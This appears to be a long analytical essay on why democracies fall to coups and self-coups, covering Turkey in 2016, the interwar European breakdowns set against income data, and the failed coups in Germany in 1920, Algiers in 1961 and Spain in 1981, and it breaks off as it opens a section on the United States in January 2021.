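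Turkey's general staff later said that 8,651 soldiers, about 1.5 percent of the force, took part in the 2016 coup attempt. The Greek colonels had succeeded with a small group in 1967, but they had arrested the prime minister in his home, and the chief of the army staff had joined them. In Turkey the top commanders refused to join, and undecided officers could see on television that the government was still functioning. Crowds made it harder for hesitant soldiers to go on, but most units had already failed to move before the crowds gathered. This suggests that the early leak of the plot and the senior command's refusal mattered more.

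The 2016 coup attempt in Turkey failed partly because one major changed his mind. Had it succeeded, it would have broken even the narrower rule that older, wealthy democracies do not fall to coups. Elected governments had ruled Turkey since 1983, and Brownlee and Miao estimate its income per person at about $10,300 in 1985 dollars, about 70 percent above the threshold. Turkey's status as a democracy was disputed. V-Dem had already downgraded it, but Good Authority notes that Freedom House still listed it as an electoral democracy in 2015, and voters denied the AKP a majority in June of that year.

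### Who organized it?

The Turkish government says that Gülen ordered the coup, and some of the evidence is strong. Gendarmes near Akıncı detained Adil Öksüz, a theology lecturer whom investigators call the movement's chief contact in the air force. A court released him, and he vanished. Security cameras showed several civilians with ties to Gülen's movement inside the base that night. Akar testified that an officer there had offered to put him in touch with Gülen, though the officer denied it. Akar's own aide confessed to being a follower, but photographs from that time show injuries that suggest he was beaten.

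Gülen condemned the coup and denied any part in it until his death in 2024, and the United States never extradited him. According to a leaked EU intelligence assessment from August 2016, a mixture of Gülenists, secularists and opportunists carried out the coup, and it was doubtful that Gülen himself directed it. In 2017 the Foreign Affairs Committee of the British House of Commons accepted that individual Gülenists had taken part but found the evidence against the organization as a whole inconclusive. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service said Turkey had not convinced him.

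Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, then Turkey's opposition leader, went further and called it a "controlled coup", one the government knew about and let happen. The hours between the major's warning and the first troop movements are hard to explain, and Erdoğan said he first heard the news from his brother-in-law. Neither Akar nor the director of MİT testified in person before parliament's inquiry. But the government would have taken an extraordinary risk by letting jets bomb parliament and commandos hunt the president, and confusion explains the delay just as well. The economist Dani Rodrik, who had helped expose the Sledgehammer forgeries, concluded that Gülenist officers probably led the attempt. That is the most plausible reading of the public evidence, but it leaves open whether Gülen gave an order.

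### The purge

Erdoğan called the coup "a gift from God" within hours. On July 20 his government declared a state of emergency that lasted two years. It dismissed more than 125,000 public employees by decree, including thousands of judges, teachers and academics, and closed well over a hundred media outlets. Within two weeks it had discharged about four in ten generals and admirals. It also closed the military academies, placed the service commanders under the defense minister and moved the gendarmerie to the interior ministry.

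In April 2017, with the state of emergency still in force, 51.4 percent of voters approved amendments to the 1982 constitution that abolished the office of prime minister and gave its powers to the president. Several datasets record this incumbent takeover as the end of Turkish democracy. The army has obeyed the government since. The defense ministry expelled five of the newly commissioned lieutenants who drew their swords at their 2024 graduation and chanted that they were Mustafa Kemal's soldiers.

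### Why the two countries diverged

In *The Mechanics of Regime Instability in Latin America*, Przeworski argues that income makes democracies last, but that past experiences with democracy destabilize democracies and dictatorships alike, so countries that first try democracy while poor go through more upheaval. He was writing about Latin America, but Thailand after 1932 and Turkey after 1950 fit this pattern, which offers a reason why both were unstable for so long. Because the argument applies to both countries, it can't explain why the Turkish army lost its political role while the Thai army kept its own.

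One difference between the two countries is which political side gained from growth. In Thailand, much of the new wealth and the educated middle class was in and around Bangkok, while the largest bloc of votes was in the north and northeast. Wealthier Thais repeatedly lost elections to Thaksin's parties, and many came to see the army and the courts as protection against the majority. The Wilson Center fellow argues that wealth usually protects democracy by lowering the stakes of holding office, and that populist politics raises them again. That describes Bangkok in 2006 and 2014 well. In Turkey, according to Good Authority, the middle class doubled in size under the AKP, and Erdoğan held together an alliance of poor voters and business owners, which gave him both money and votes when the generals challenged him in 2007.

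The Turkish army's claim to guardianship rested on statutes, a council and a constitution that a determined majority in parliament could change, and the prospect of EU membership gave even secular Turks a reason to support the changes. The Thai army's claim to authority rests on its bond with the king, and the law against insulting the monarchy makes it dangerous to question that bond in public. The courts or the army also removed Thai governments before they could change the promotion system or bring coup leaders to trial.

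Two countries are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered. Turkey also shows that bringing an army under civilian control doesn't necessarily strengthen democracy. Erdoğan used the courts and the promotion lists to break the generals' veto, and the same methods later worked against judges, journalists and rival parties.

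## Were the democracies that collapsed between the world wars wealthy?

None of the European democracies that collapsed between the wars was wealthy by the 1997 income threshold. Compared with other countries of their time, Germany and Austria were fairly well off and most of the others were poor. People who doubt that wealth protects democracy point to Germany, one of the world's leading industrial countries when Hitler took power in 1933, more often than to Thailand or Turkey, which had coups after they were no longer poor.

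### How they fell

Cornell, Møller and Skaaning (2017), in *The Real Lessons of the Interwar Years*, used historians' accounts to identify every democracy that existed between 1918 and 1939. They counted a country as democratic if its elections were genuinely competitive, even if not entirely free. They found 44 separate periods of democracy worldwide, 27 of which broke down before 1939. The table uses their dates for Europe and adds Portugal, which they leave out. The last column ranks countries by average income between 1925 and 1934.

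| Country and year | Years as a democracy | How democracy ended | Income rank among 27 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 1922 | 3 | Mussolini's appointment, then takeover | 21 |
| Poland, 1926 | 7 | Coup | 24 |
| Portugal, 1926 | Disputed | Coup | Not ranked |
| Lithuania, 1926 | 6 | Coup | 27 |
| Yugoslavia, 1929 | 9 | Self-coup by the king | Not ranked |
| Romania, 1930 | 2 | King removed the elected government | 25 |
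| Germany, 1933 | 14 | Hitler's appointment, then takeover | 12 |
| Austria, 1933 | 13 | Self-coup by the chancellor | 14 |
| Estonia, 1934 | 15 | Self-coup by the head of government | 23 |
| Latvia, 1934 | 14 | Self-coup by the prime minister | 22 |
| Bulgaria, 1934 | 3 | Coup | 26 |
| Greece, 1935 | 9 | Coup | 19 |
| Spain, 1936 | 5 | Failed coup, then civil war | 15 |
| Czechoslovakia, 1938 | 19 | German pressure and annexation | 17 |

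Soldiers overthrew three governments in 1926. In May Józef Piłsudski, the marshal who had led Poland to independence but was then out of office, marched on Warsaw with loyal regiments. Nearly 400 people died in three days of fighting, and striking railway workers delayed trains bringing troops to help the government. Piłsudski kept parliament open but manipulated later elections. In Portugal General Manuel Gomes da Costa set out for Lisbon from Braga, in the north, and the government resigned within days. The dictatorship that followed lasted until 1974. In December Lithuanian officers forced out a left-of-center government that had planned to cut defense spending and discharge much of the army.

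Elsewhere, people already in office ended democracy. In March 1933 the three presiding officers of Austria's parliament resigned during a quarrel over a vote. Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss announced that parliament had shut itself down, sent police to stop it from meeting again, and ruled by decree. The following February his army crushed the Social Democrats' militia, shelling workers' housing in Vienna.

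Konstantin Päts, Estonia's acting head of state, was a candidate in the election due in April 1934. In March he and General Johan Laidoner, a rival candidate, had the leaders of a radical veterans' movement arrested, and Päts called off the vote. Cornell and colleagues describe this as a preemptive coup against challengers further to the right. In May Latvia's prime minister, Kārlis Ulmanis, took control of state and party offices with the help of his war minister and a paramilitary guard.

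Mussolini and Hitler both came to power by appointment, though both had armed followers in the streets. In October 1922, as Fascists converged on Rome, King Victor Emmanuel III refused to sign a martial law decree and asked Mussolini to form a government. In Germany, parts of the army tried and failed to overthrow the republic in the Kapp putsch of 1920. From 1930, President Paul von Hindenburg chose chancellors who had no majority in parliament, and in January 1933 he appointed Hitler to lead a mostly conservative cabinet. After a fire destroyed the parliament building, Hitler persuaded Hindenburg to suspend civil liberties. On March 23, with Communist deputies in jail or in hiding, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament. Brownlee and Miao, in *Why Democracies Survive*, class the act as a self-coup.

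In Europe, successful coups happened mostly in the poorest democracies, while Germany and Austria, the two richest that fell, lost their democracies to leaders already in office. Spain was also richer than most, but its officers failed to take Madrid or Barcelona in July 1936 and needed nearly three years of civil war to win. Argentina does not fit this pattern, because its army overthrew an elected president in September 1930, when the country was about as rich as Germany. Its democracy was fourteen years old, counting from the first presidential election by secret ballot and universal male suffrage.

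### Their incomes in dollars

Przeworski and Limongi support their claim about the years before 1950 by extrapolating 1950 incomes backward in a footnote, a procedure they call "rather heroic". The Maddison Project, which continues the economist Angus Maddison's historical income estimates, provides a second set of figures. The series is in 2011 dollars but compares countries at 1990 prices for all years up to 1990, according to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024). The Maddison figures below are rounded, and the benchmark, Argentina's income in 1975, is about $12,900 in that series.

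| Country and year | Przeworski and Limongi (1985 dollars) | Share of the $6,055 threshold | Maddison series (2011 dollars) | Share of Argentina's 1975 income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1933 | 1,474 | 24 percent | about 5,700 | about 44 percent |
| Austria, 1934 | 1,825 | 30 percent | about 4,500 | about 35 percent |
| Italy, 1922 | 1,814 | 30 percent | about 4,000 | about 30 percent |
| Finland, 1930 | 1,974 | 33 percent | about 4,200 | about 33 percent |

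Przeworski and Limongi say the incomes at which these democracies fell were "an order of magnitude lower" than the threshold, but they were a quarter to a third of it. Their figure for Germany is also hard to believe, since it makes Germany poorer than Finland or Italy. Their method probably understates German income because it starts from 1950, when the country had not yet fully recovered from the war. They count Finland as a breakdown because of the events of 1930, when parliament passed anticommunist laws under pressure from the far right, but Cornell and colleagues count it as a democracy that survived.

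Income estimates for Eastern Europe are less certain. Those for Estonia in 1929 differ by more than a quarter, and Bukowski (2025) has rebuilt Poland's interwar accounts by region and sector. But no plausible revision would bring these countries near the threshold. Even in 1938, Estonia and Lithuania had incomes per person below $4,000 in 2011 dollars.

Judging by the postwar record, the failure of German democracy was not surprising. Przeworski and Limongi's estimate puts Germany in the $1,001 to $2,000 income band, and Maddison's puts it in the next band up. Democracies in those two bands fell after 1950 at rates that imply a four-in-ten to six-in-ten chance of falling within fourteen years.

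The threshold does much less to explain why other democracies survived. In the Maddison series, even the United States, at about $11,000 per person in 1929, was poorer than Argentina in 1975. Hardly any interwar democracy was rich enough to be a counterexample to the rule, so the claim that no rich democracy fell before 1950 adds almost nothing to the postwar evidence.

### Their rank among the countries of the day

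The democracies that collapsed can also be compared with other countries of their time. In 1938 the economist Colin Clark published the first broad comparison of national incomes that allowed for differences in prices. *The economic output growth of Baltic countries in 1913–1938* (Norkus 2018) divides Clark's totals by population to rank 27 countries. The United States comes first, with $533 per person in 1929 dollars. Germany has $271, Austria $242, Spain $226, Italy $131 and Lithuania, in last place, $80.

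The eleven richest countries on the list all remained democracies until the war, which fits the idea that relative wealth helps democracies survive. Among the countries just below them, income is a poor guide to which democracies survived. Germany was slightly richer than Belgium and clearly richer than Norway, Czechoslovakia and Finland, but all four stayed democratic longer than Germany did. Finland's income was close to those of Italy, Latvia and Estonia, where democracy collapsed. Clark's figures are rough, and later estimates reverse some of his rankings, such as Spain's above Norway, but they also show Germany richer than Norway, Finland and Czechoslovakia in 1929.

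Interwar Germany's income was about half that of the United States. So was Argentina's in 1975, so a threshold set relative to the richest large economy would rank the two about equally. Turkey and Hungary have roughly half the American income today. Whether the interwar collapses count as failures of wealthy democracies depends on why wealth matters. If it protects democracy because people with comfortable lives have more to lose from a fight over power, absolute income is the right measure, and interwar Germans were poor. If the protection comes from having a modern economy and an educated population by the standards of the time, Germany is a serious counterexample.

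### Why others survived the same Depression

The slump that began in 1929 hit democracies that survived as hard as those that fell. By 1933, output per person had fallen by about 30 percent in the United States, more than in Germany. Cornell and colleagues found in a statistical analysis that economic crisis in itself was not an important cause of democratic breakdown between the wars. In their later book, *Democratic Stability in an Age of Crisis*, they acknowledge that it may have contributed in some countries, including Germany.

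Cornell and colleagues' main finding is that democracies with more prewar experience were more likely to survive. Of the 27 European countries and former British settler colonies they studied, twelve had been democracies for at least ten years before the First World War, and all twelve survived as democracies until 1939. Of the other fifteen, only Sweden, Finland and Czechoslovakia survived, and Czechoslovakia only until October 1938. If experience made no difference, the chance that all twelve would be among the fifteen survivors would be about 1 in 38,000. That figure overstates the evidence because it treats the twelve as independent cases, when six of them are Britain and countries it had once ruled. One of the six, Ireland, became independent only in 1922, but Cornell and colleagues credit it with Britain's prewar record.

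They also stress the "associational landscape", meaning a country's voluntary organizations and well-rooted political parties. Where unions, farmers' groups and parties had long represented people, voters with grievances could turn to them. Parties that had lost elections and later returned to office had reason to expect they could do so again, and they had learned to trust their rivals enough to make deals.

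On January 30, 1933, the day Hitler became chancellor, three of Denmark's four main parties agreed on a package of measures against the Depression. When the Conservatives' youth wing began to wear uniforms like those of fascist parties, the party's leader denounced it and helped put moderates in charge. The Danish Nazis won 1.9 percent of the vote in 1939. In Belgium, a fascist-inspired Catholic party called Rex did well in the 1936 election. When its leader, Léon Degrelle, ran in a Brussels by-election the next year, every other party, including the Communists, backed a single opponent, who beat him easily.

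This theory fits Germany, Austria and northern Italy less well, because they also had dense networks of clubs, unions and churches. Some scholars argue that these networks helped antidemocratic movements recruit, and Cornell and colleagues concede that this may have happened there. They respond that all three democracies were new and had other burdens. Germany and Austria had lost territory and owed ruinous war debts, many Italians felt cheated by the peace settlement, and all three countries had powerful landowning aristocracies. Each explanation is reasonable, but with so many for only three countries, it is hard to tell which mattered.

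Experience with democracy did not always save it outside Europe. Uruguay had held competitive elections before the war, but its elected president, Gabriel Terra, dissolved parliament in March 1933 with the help of the police. *Democratic Stability in an Age of Crisis* attributes the collapse to weak civil society alongside strong parties, and notes that democracy returned soon after the economic crisis ended.

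The effect of a democracy's age is also hard to separate from other advantages. The old democracies were generally richer, had kept stable borders or won the First World War, and may have been sturdier from the start. Cornell and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They argue that older social and economic conditions set each country's basic risk, and that these conditions produced resilience through democratic experience and strong associations.

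### Can the 1930s tell us about democracies today?

The day before the 2016 American election, the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt compared Donald Trump's rise, and mainstream Republicans' tolerance of it, to events in interwar Italy and Germany. They warned that Western democracies were not immune to collapse. In an article written in reply, Cornell and colleagues argue that established democracies were resilient in the interwar years, since only new ones fell.

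In *Democracy under pressure*, a review of the later debate, Skaaning (2022) adds that popular books draw almost entirely on democracies that failed. A reader who studies only Germany and Italy cannot learn which of their troubles also occurred in Denmark and Britain, where democracy survived. He also notes that countries today are richer and have longer democratic histories than those of the interwar years, and that democracy now has no strong ideological rival. Skaaning co-wrote the interwar study, so his review is not independent confirmation of it.

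Brownlee and Miao reach a similar conclusion with different data. In their model, the yearly risk of breakdown was about two percentage points higher between the wars than in later periods. They argue that Fascist Italy and Nazi Germany are notorious because these cases were so exceptional, and they find no sign of a comparable wave of collapses now. More worryingly, their estimate also suggests that a hostile period can make democracies less safe than their incomes would predict.

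Mounk (2022), in *The Danger is Real*, accepts that wealth predicts democratic survival but rejects Brownlee and Miao's confidence about the present. His main objection is that they sort democracies into those that broke down and those that survived, and list the United States, Hungary, Poland and Brazil among the survivors. The struggle in these countries was still going on, he argues, so counting them as successes assumes what Brownlee and Miao set out to prove. He adds that an elected government can do great harm without ending democracy. He is right that a democracy still under attack is not yet evidence of resilience. But his objection does not apply to the interwar findings, because we know which of those democracies lasted until the war.

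Daniel Treisman, writing for Good Authority, emphasizes age. He describes the European democracies that collapsed in the 1930s as "young and fragile" and says they had not fully recovered from a devastating war when the Depression began. He estimates that the yearly risk of democratic breakdown in Germany in 1932 was 78 times that in the United States in 2016.

The record of the twelve old democracies that survived the 1930s is better evidence about resisting extremist movements than about restraining an elected president today. Their interwar fascists mostly led small outside parties, which the established parties could defeat by refusing to work with them, as Belgium's did with Degrelle. That defense is not available when the leader who wants to stay in power already heads one of the main parties, a problem these democracies hardly faced.

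## Why did coups fail in Germany in 1920, Algiers in 1961 and Spain in 1981?

Germany's new republic survived a military coup in March 1920, when it was sixteen months old, and lasted until Hitler destroyed it in 1933. The rebels held Berlin for about five days, but civil servants and workers refused to cooperate with them. In 1961, French conscripts helped defeat four generals who had seized Algiers. In Spain in 1981, most commanders obeyed the King instead of the plotters who claimed to be acting for him.

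### The Kapp putsch

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men, so the government had to disband many of the volunteer units it had used against left-wing uprisings. In February 1920 the defense minister, Gustav Noske, ordered the dissolution of the Ehrhardt Marine Brigade, which had up to 6,000 men and a camp just west of Berlin. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the regular troops in the capital, refused to let it be disbanded. On March 10 he told President Friedrich Ebert to call new elections, appoint experts as ministers and put him in command of the whole army. Ebert and Noske refused, and Noske told him to resign.

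Lüttwitz had been plotting with Wolfgang Kapp, a Prussian official who had helped found a nationalist party during the war. Late on March 12 the brigade set out for Berlin. Noske met his senior officers in the middle of the night and asked them to defend the government. General Walther Reinhardt, the head of the army, wanted to fight, but almost everyone else refused, including Hans von Seeckt, the army's leading staff officer. Seeckt supposedly said that troops do not fire on troops, though historians doubt the wording. Ebert and most of the cabinet fled by car before dawn, the brigade marched in at about 6 a.m., and Kapp declared himself chancellor.

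The rebels had taken the capital without a fight. Commanders in East Prussia and Silesia recognized Kapp, as did the head of the navy, while many others waited to see what would happen.

As the government fled, its press chief called for a general strike in the names of Ebert and the other Social Democratic ministers. The trade unions called one the same day. The Communist leaders at first refused to help a republic they despised but soon joined. March 13 was a Saturday, so the strike took full effect on Monday, when as many as 12 million people stayed away from work. Berlin had no trams or newspapers, and most of the city lost its gas, electricity and water.

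Kapp couldn't get the ministries to work for him either. Senior civil servants refused his orders, and the central bank would not release money without an authorized signature. According to a well-known story, Kapp suggested that Captain Hermann Ehrhardt, the brigade's leader, take the cash by force, and Ehrhardt replied that he was not a bank robber. Because the printers were on strike, Kapp could barely publish his decrees.

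By March 17 some of the Berlin garrison had mutinied against officers who supported Kapp, and the city's security police wanted him gone. Kapp resigned that day and flew to Sweden, and Lüttwitz stepped down a few hours later. As the brigade left the city, its men fired into a jeering crowd and killed twelve people.

The strike and the officials' refusal defeated Kapp, but they did not make the army loyal. Workers in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, turned the strike into an armed uprising. The government sent soldiers to crush it, including volunteer units that had sided with Kapp days earlier, and these forces killed more than 1,000 people. In Bavaria, the regional army commander used the crisis to push out the Social Democratic state government. Ebert made Seeckt, who had refused to defend him, head of the army. Parliament passed an amnesty, and only one of the putsch's leaders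 went to prison.

### How the threat of a coup succeeded in May 1958

In May 1958 French officers in Algeria brought down a government without fighting a battle. Algeria was legally part of France and had about a million European settlers, and the army had been fighting an independence movement there, the National Liberation Front, since 1954. On May 13 the National Assembly was about to vote on a new prime minister, Pierre Pflimlin, whom the settlers suspected of wanting to negotiate. A crowd stormed the government headquarters in Algiers. General Jacques Massu, who commanded the paratroopers in the city, became head of a Committee of Public Safety and called for the return of Charles de Gaulle, France's wartime leader, who had been out of office since 1946. General Raoul Salan, the commander in chief in Algeria, repeated the call two days later.

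The assembly confirmed Pflimlin anyway. On May 24 paratroopers from Algeria took Corsica, where the gendarmes did not resist. The government sent riot police to retake the island, but the paratroopers disarmed them. Officers then prepared Operation Resurrection, a landing of paratroopers around Paris. The interior minister could not count on the police or the army units near the capital. The largest union federation, which was close to the Communists, called a strike for May 27, but few workers joined. Pflimlin resigned the next day. President René Coty threatened to resign unless the assembly accepted de Gaulle, and on June 1 it did, by 329 votes to 224.

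De Gaulle took office legally, but under a military threat that he had declined to condemn. Historians disagree about whether he would have approved the landing. In September about 80 percent of voters accepted his constitution, which replaced the Fourth Republic with the Fifth.

France was slightly below the income threshold in 1958. The Maddison series puts its income that year at about $11,000 in 2011 dollars, or about 85 percent of Argentina's in 1975. Applying that percentage to the threshold gives roughly $5,100 in 1985 dollars. If France's democracy broke down in 1958, only Argentina's fell at a higher income before 1990.

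The Polity dataset shows a breakdown because its coders lowered France's score from 10 to 5, one point below the usual threshold for a democracy. The new constitution had made the president much stronger and parliament weaker. France's score stayed below the threshold until 1969.

Treisman leaves out France in 1958, but his definition of a coup covers threats of violence, and Salan's officers threatened violence. A better reason to leave the case out is that the army removed a government and helped bring about a new constitution but did not end French democracy. France held competitive elections that November, and de Gaulle left office in 1969 after losing a referendum. By the rules of Przeworski and Limongi, France remained a democracy throughout.

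### Algiers, April 1961

The officers who had brought de Gaulle back expected him to keep Algeria French. Instead he moved toward granting it independence, and in January 1961 three-quarters of voters approved self-determination for Algeria. Four retired generals decided to stop him. Maurice Challe and Salan had been commanders in chief in Algeria, Edmond Jouhaud had led the air force, and André Zeller had led the army. Challe seems to have hoped to present France with a quick victory in the war, and he had no detailed plan for governing in Paris.

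In the early hours of April 22 the 1st Foreign Parachute Regiment, a Foreign Legion unit under Major Hélie Denoix de Saint Marc, took the main buildings in Algiers. Its men arrested the government's chief representative, a visiting minister and the commander in chief. That morning the radio announced that the army had taken control of Algeria and the Sahara. Several other regiments, mostly paratroopers, joined the coup, but most of the more than 400,000 French troops in Algeria did not. Police in Paris arrested a general and other accomplices before they could act.

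On the evening of April 23 de Gaulle spoke on television and radio, wearing his general's uniform. He mocked the rebels as a "handful of retired generals" and forbade every French citizen, and above all every soldier, to obey their orders. He took emergency powers under Article 16 of the new constitution and kept them until the end of September. Later that night his prime minister, Michel Debré, warned that paratroopers might land near Paris and asked people to go to the airfields and reason with them. On April 24 about ten million workers stopped work for an hour.

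Soldiers in Algeria heard de Gaulle on transistor radios, which many conscripts owned. Conscripts refused to leave their barracks, disobeyed officers who had joined the revolt and in some places locked them up. Air force crews flew transport planes to France, which left the generals unable to attempt a landing there. The rebels abandoned Algiers on the night of April 25, and Challe surrendered the next day. One soldier had died. Challe and Zeller received 15-year sentences, while Salan and Jouhaud went underground and led a terrorist campaign.

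The conscripts with their radios did much to defeat the Algiers coup, as the popular French account holds, but some senior officers had already refused to join. General Henri de Pouilly, who commanded the army in the Oran region, turned the plotters down on the first day, so they did not have the support of all three regional commanders. The commander at Constantine joined them and then backed out. The army's commanders were therefore already divided when de Gaulle gave his speech, and the conscripts' refusal made it impossible for the plotters to win over the rest.

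In 1961, France's income was about 95 percent of Argentina's in 1975, and the country had been a democracy since the 1870s, except during the German occupation and the Vichy regime. The 1961 attempt is therefore the closest of these to a test of the rule about old, wealthy democracies, although France was slightly too poor to count.

### Spain, February 23, 1981

When its officers rebelled in 1981, Spain was above the Argentine income threshold and its democracy was less than four years old. Przeworski and Limongi's list of rich dictatorships ranks Spain above Gabon, which was also over the threshold, so Spain had crossed it before Francisco Franco's regime gave way to elections in 1977. The Maddison series puts Spain's income in 1980 at about $14,700 in 2011 dollars, roughly 13 percent above the threshold.

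Spanish officers resented the legalization of the Communist Party, the grant of self-government to Catalonia and the Basque Country, and the killings by the Basque separatist group ETA, which murdered 93 people in 1980. *The 1981 coup d’état and trial in Spain* (Powell, 2019) describes two plots that preceded the coup. The authorities uncovered the first in November 1978, and a military court sentenced its leader, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero of the Civil Guard, to only seven months. When they uncovered the second in 1979, the government merely transferred its leader, General Luis Torres Rojas, away from Madrid. Powell concludes that this leniency encouraged the plotters.

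Historians usually name Tejero and two generals, Jaime Milans del Bosch and Alfonso Armada, as the leaders of the 1981 coup (Muñoz Bolaños, *La V Región Militar durante el golpe de Estado del 23-F*). The three wanted different things. Armada, a former head of King Juan Carlos's household, hoped to become prime minister of a broad coalition without bloodshed. This idea was called Operación De Gaulle, after de Gaulle's return to power in 1958. Younger officers preferred to copy the Turkish coup of September 1980, and about 50 of them met in Madrid that November to discuss it. Milans, a devout monarchist who commanded the Valencia region, believed that Armada spoke for the King.

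At 6:23 p.m. on February 23, as parliament voted on a new prime minister, Tejero arrived with about 320 civil guards. Around half of them burst in, fired at the ceiling and took the cabinet and all 350 deputies hostage. At 6:45 Milans declared a state of emergency in Valencia. According to Ara's *February 23*, he sent about 2,000 soldiers and 50 vehicles into the streets.

The plotters needed the Brunete Armored Division, the army's best-equipped unit, to move into Madrid. Torres Rojas, a former commander of the division, had come back to lead it and told its current commander, General José Juste, that the King supported the uprising. Juste telephoned the palace and asked for Armada. When he learned that Armada was not there and that nobody expected him, he became suspicious, and the division's units stood down. Some of its soldiers had already taken over the state broadcaster, and they stayed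 until after 9 p.m.

The King spent the evening telephoning the generals who commanded the military regions. Because the cabinet was captive, he had junior ministers and senior officials form a temporary government. At 10:35 p.m. he sent all the regional commanders a written order to uphold the constitution, according to an unsigned account that Ara's *What do the 23-F papers leave unresolved?* (2026) describes.

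Armada went to parliament at 12:30 a.m. He told Tejero that he would offer the deputies a government led by himself, with Socialist and Communist ministers, and that Tejero and his men would fly into exile. Tejero refused and ordered him out. Powell thinks this quarrel doomed the coup. But by then the plotters had lost the tanks they needed in Madrid, and most regional commanders had promised to obey the King.

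The King's recorded message aired at 1:15 a.m. In it he said the Crown would not tolerate any attempt to interrupt democracy by force. Milans still kept his troops deployed for a time, but gave in after the King told him that no coup could "hide behind the King". According to Powell, the King sent this by telex, while *Declassification of papers on Spain's 1981 coup gives new insights* (de las Heras, 2026) reports that he said it by telephone minutes after the broadcast. Tejero surrendered around midday, nearly 18 hours after entering the chamber. A court later sentenced all three leaders to 30 years in prison.

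Some Spaniards have long suspected that the King was part of the plot. He had listened to Armada's complaints for months, and he had Armada moved to Madrid over the prime minister's objections, which helped Armada persuade Milans that he had royal backing. But the King was getting ready to play squash when the shooting started. In February 2026 the government released 153 secret documents. *Spain releases secret 1981 coup documents after 45 years* (Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono, 2026) describes notes among them by the King's secretary, according to which the King learned of the assault from live radio. The trial record is still closed, and the released files contain no recordings or transcripts of the calls from inside parliament. Powell's best argument is that the King could easily have made the coup succeed if he had wanted to, because the commanders would have followed him either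 way.

### Do officers simply join the winning side?

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh used data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews to explain why about half of all coups fail. He treats a coup as a coordination game in which each person "has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Officers want above all to avoid a civil war and to end up on the winning side, so they back whichever side they expect other officers to back. An officer who values being on the winning side at 10 points and his own political preference at 2 will join a coup he dislikes if he puts its chance of success above 60 percent. Plotters can therefore win by "making a fact", which means seizing the radio station and announcing that they have already won. If enough officers believe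 the announcement, they will join and the coup will succeed. Generals do this better than junior officers because their claims are easier to believe.

Singh's data begin in 1950 and so leave out the Kapp putsch, an omission that *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) criticizes. The many German commanders who waited in March 1920 behaved as Singh would predict. But Kapp lost, largely because of unarmed civilians, even though he held the capital and the chancellery and the government had fled. Singh gives civilians little weight unless they can influence officers. The strike probably did influence officers by convincing them that Kapp would fail, but this means that workers and officials determined what the officers came to expect.

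Algiers fits the theory better. The generals announced on the radio that the army had taken over, and de Gaulle answered with a broadcast, so every soldier knew that the others had heard the same order. But most conscripts wanted to finish their service and go home, and voters had just backed the policy that would let them do so. They were not trying to guess who would win. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* raises a similar doubt about one of Singh's cases from Ghana, in which loyal officers arrested the plotters even though the plotters controlled the message.

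Spain is the hardest of the three cases for the theory to explain. Guillermo Quintana Lacaci, the commander in Madrid, later told the defense minister that he had stopped the coup because the King ordered him to. If the King had ordered him to assault parliament, he said, "I would have done so." He was obeying a superior, regardless of who was likely to win. Orbach finds the same obedience in Japan in February 1936, when some generals sympathized with a revolt by junior officers until the emperor ordered them to crush it. Self-interest also played a part in Spain. Ara's *A group of coup plotters with links to Tejero planned to kill* describes a handwritten note about General Jesús González del Yerro, the first commander to offer the King his support. According to the note, he disliked Milans and objected to how the coup had been organized, but not to coups in general. The allegation is unconfirmed.

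The King's broadcast also came too late to explain more than part of the coup's failure. The Brunete Division had stood down hours earlier, and the commanders already had their orders. The speech mainly reassured the public and kept officers from claiming royal approval. In Algiers, de Gaulle spoke while much of the army was still undecided, so his broadcast probably changed the outcome more.

Singh's theory also suggests why a failed coup can make the next one less likely. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) presents a formal model in which officers join a coup only if others do. In the model, once a regime has survived an attempt, everyone knows that it is strong, and even unhappy officers hold back because they expect nobody to follow them. Spain's plots of 1978 and 1979 did not demonstrate the regime's strength in this way, because the authorities stopped them before any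 commander had to choose a side. Commanders had to choose in 1981. Police uncovered another plot in 1982, but no officer has led troops against a Spanish government since 1981.

### Who refused

| | Share of Argentina's 1975 income | Who refused to cooperate | Public signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1920 | About a third | Civil servants, workers, later some soldiers and police | Strike call on the first day |
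| France, 1958 | About 85 percent | Few people on whom the government relied would fight for it | None strong enough |
| Algiers, 1961 | About 95 percent | Some senior officers, air crews, conscripts | De Gaulle's broadcast on the second evening |
| Spain, 1981 | About 113 percent | The Brunete Division's commander, most regional commanders | King's broadcast after almost seven hours |

The plotters in 1920, 1961 and 1981 had enough men to take a few buildings or a city, but they needed many more people to obey them afterward. Kapp needed clerks to release money and workers to run the power stations. Challe needed conscripts to hold Algeria while his paratroopers moved, and Tejero needed other officers to send tanks. No single group's refusal explains all three failures. Workers were decisive in Germany but marginal in Spain, where most people stayed home that night and listened to the radio.

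Soldiers' refusal to fight does not always protect an elected government. Noske's officers would not fire on the Ehrhardt Brigade in 1920, and the French government in 1958 could not find enough soldiers and police willing to fight the paratroopers. In Greece in 1967, the troops obeyed the colonels, and neither the King nor the generals gave the army an early order to resist. The public signals in Algiers and Spain worked partly because the French president and the Spanish King were still free, as Turkey's president was in 2016, and had legal authority to command soldiers.

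## Were the events in the United States in 2021, Brazil in 2022 and South Korea in 2024 coup attempts?

The events in the United States in January 2021, Brazil in late 2022 and South Korea in December 2024 are better described as attempted self-coups than as attempted coups, because the threat came from the president's own office. In Algiers, Spain and Turkey, by contrast, a head of state told the armed forces to resist a coup. The American case is the hardest to classify, because no soldiers or police acted on the president's behalf.

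### Washington, November 2020 to January 2021

President Donald Trump lost the November 3, 2020, election to Joe Biden by 306 electoral votes to 232. He claimed fraud, and he and his allies lost nearly all of about sixty lawsuits over the result. Republicans in seven states that Biden had won signed certificates naming themselves as electors. On January 2, 2021, Trump called Georgia's chief election official and asked him to "find" 11,780 votes, one more than Biden's margin there. He also pressed Vice President Mike Pence to reject votes from disputed states when Pence presided over Congress's count of the electoral votes on January 6.

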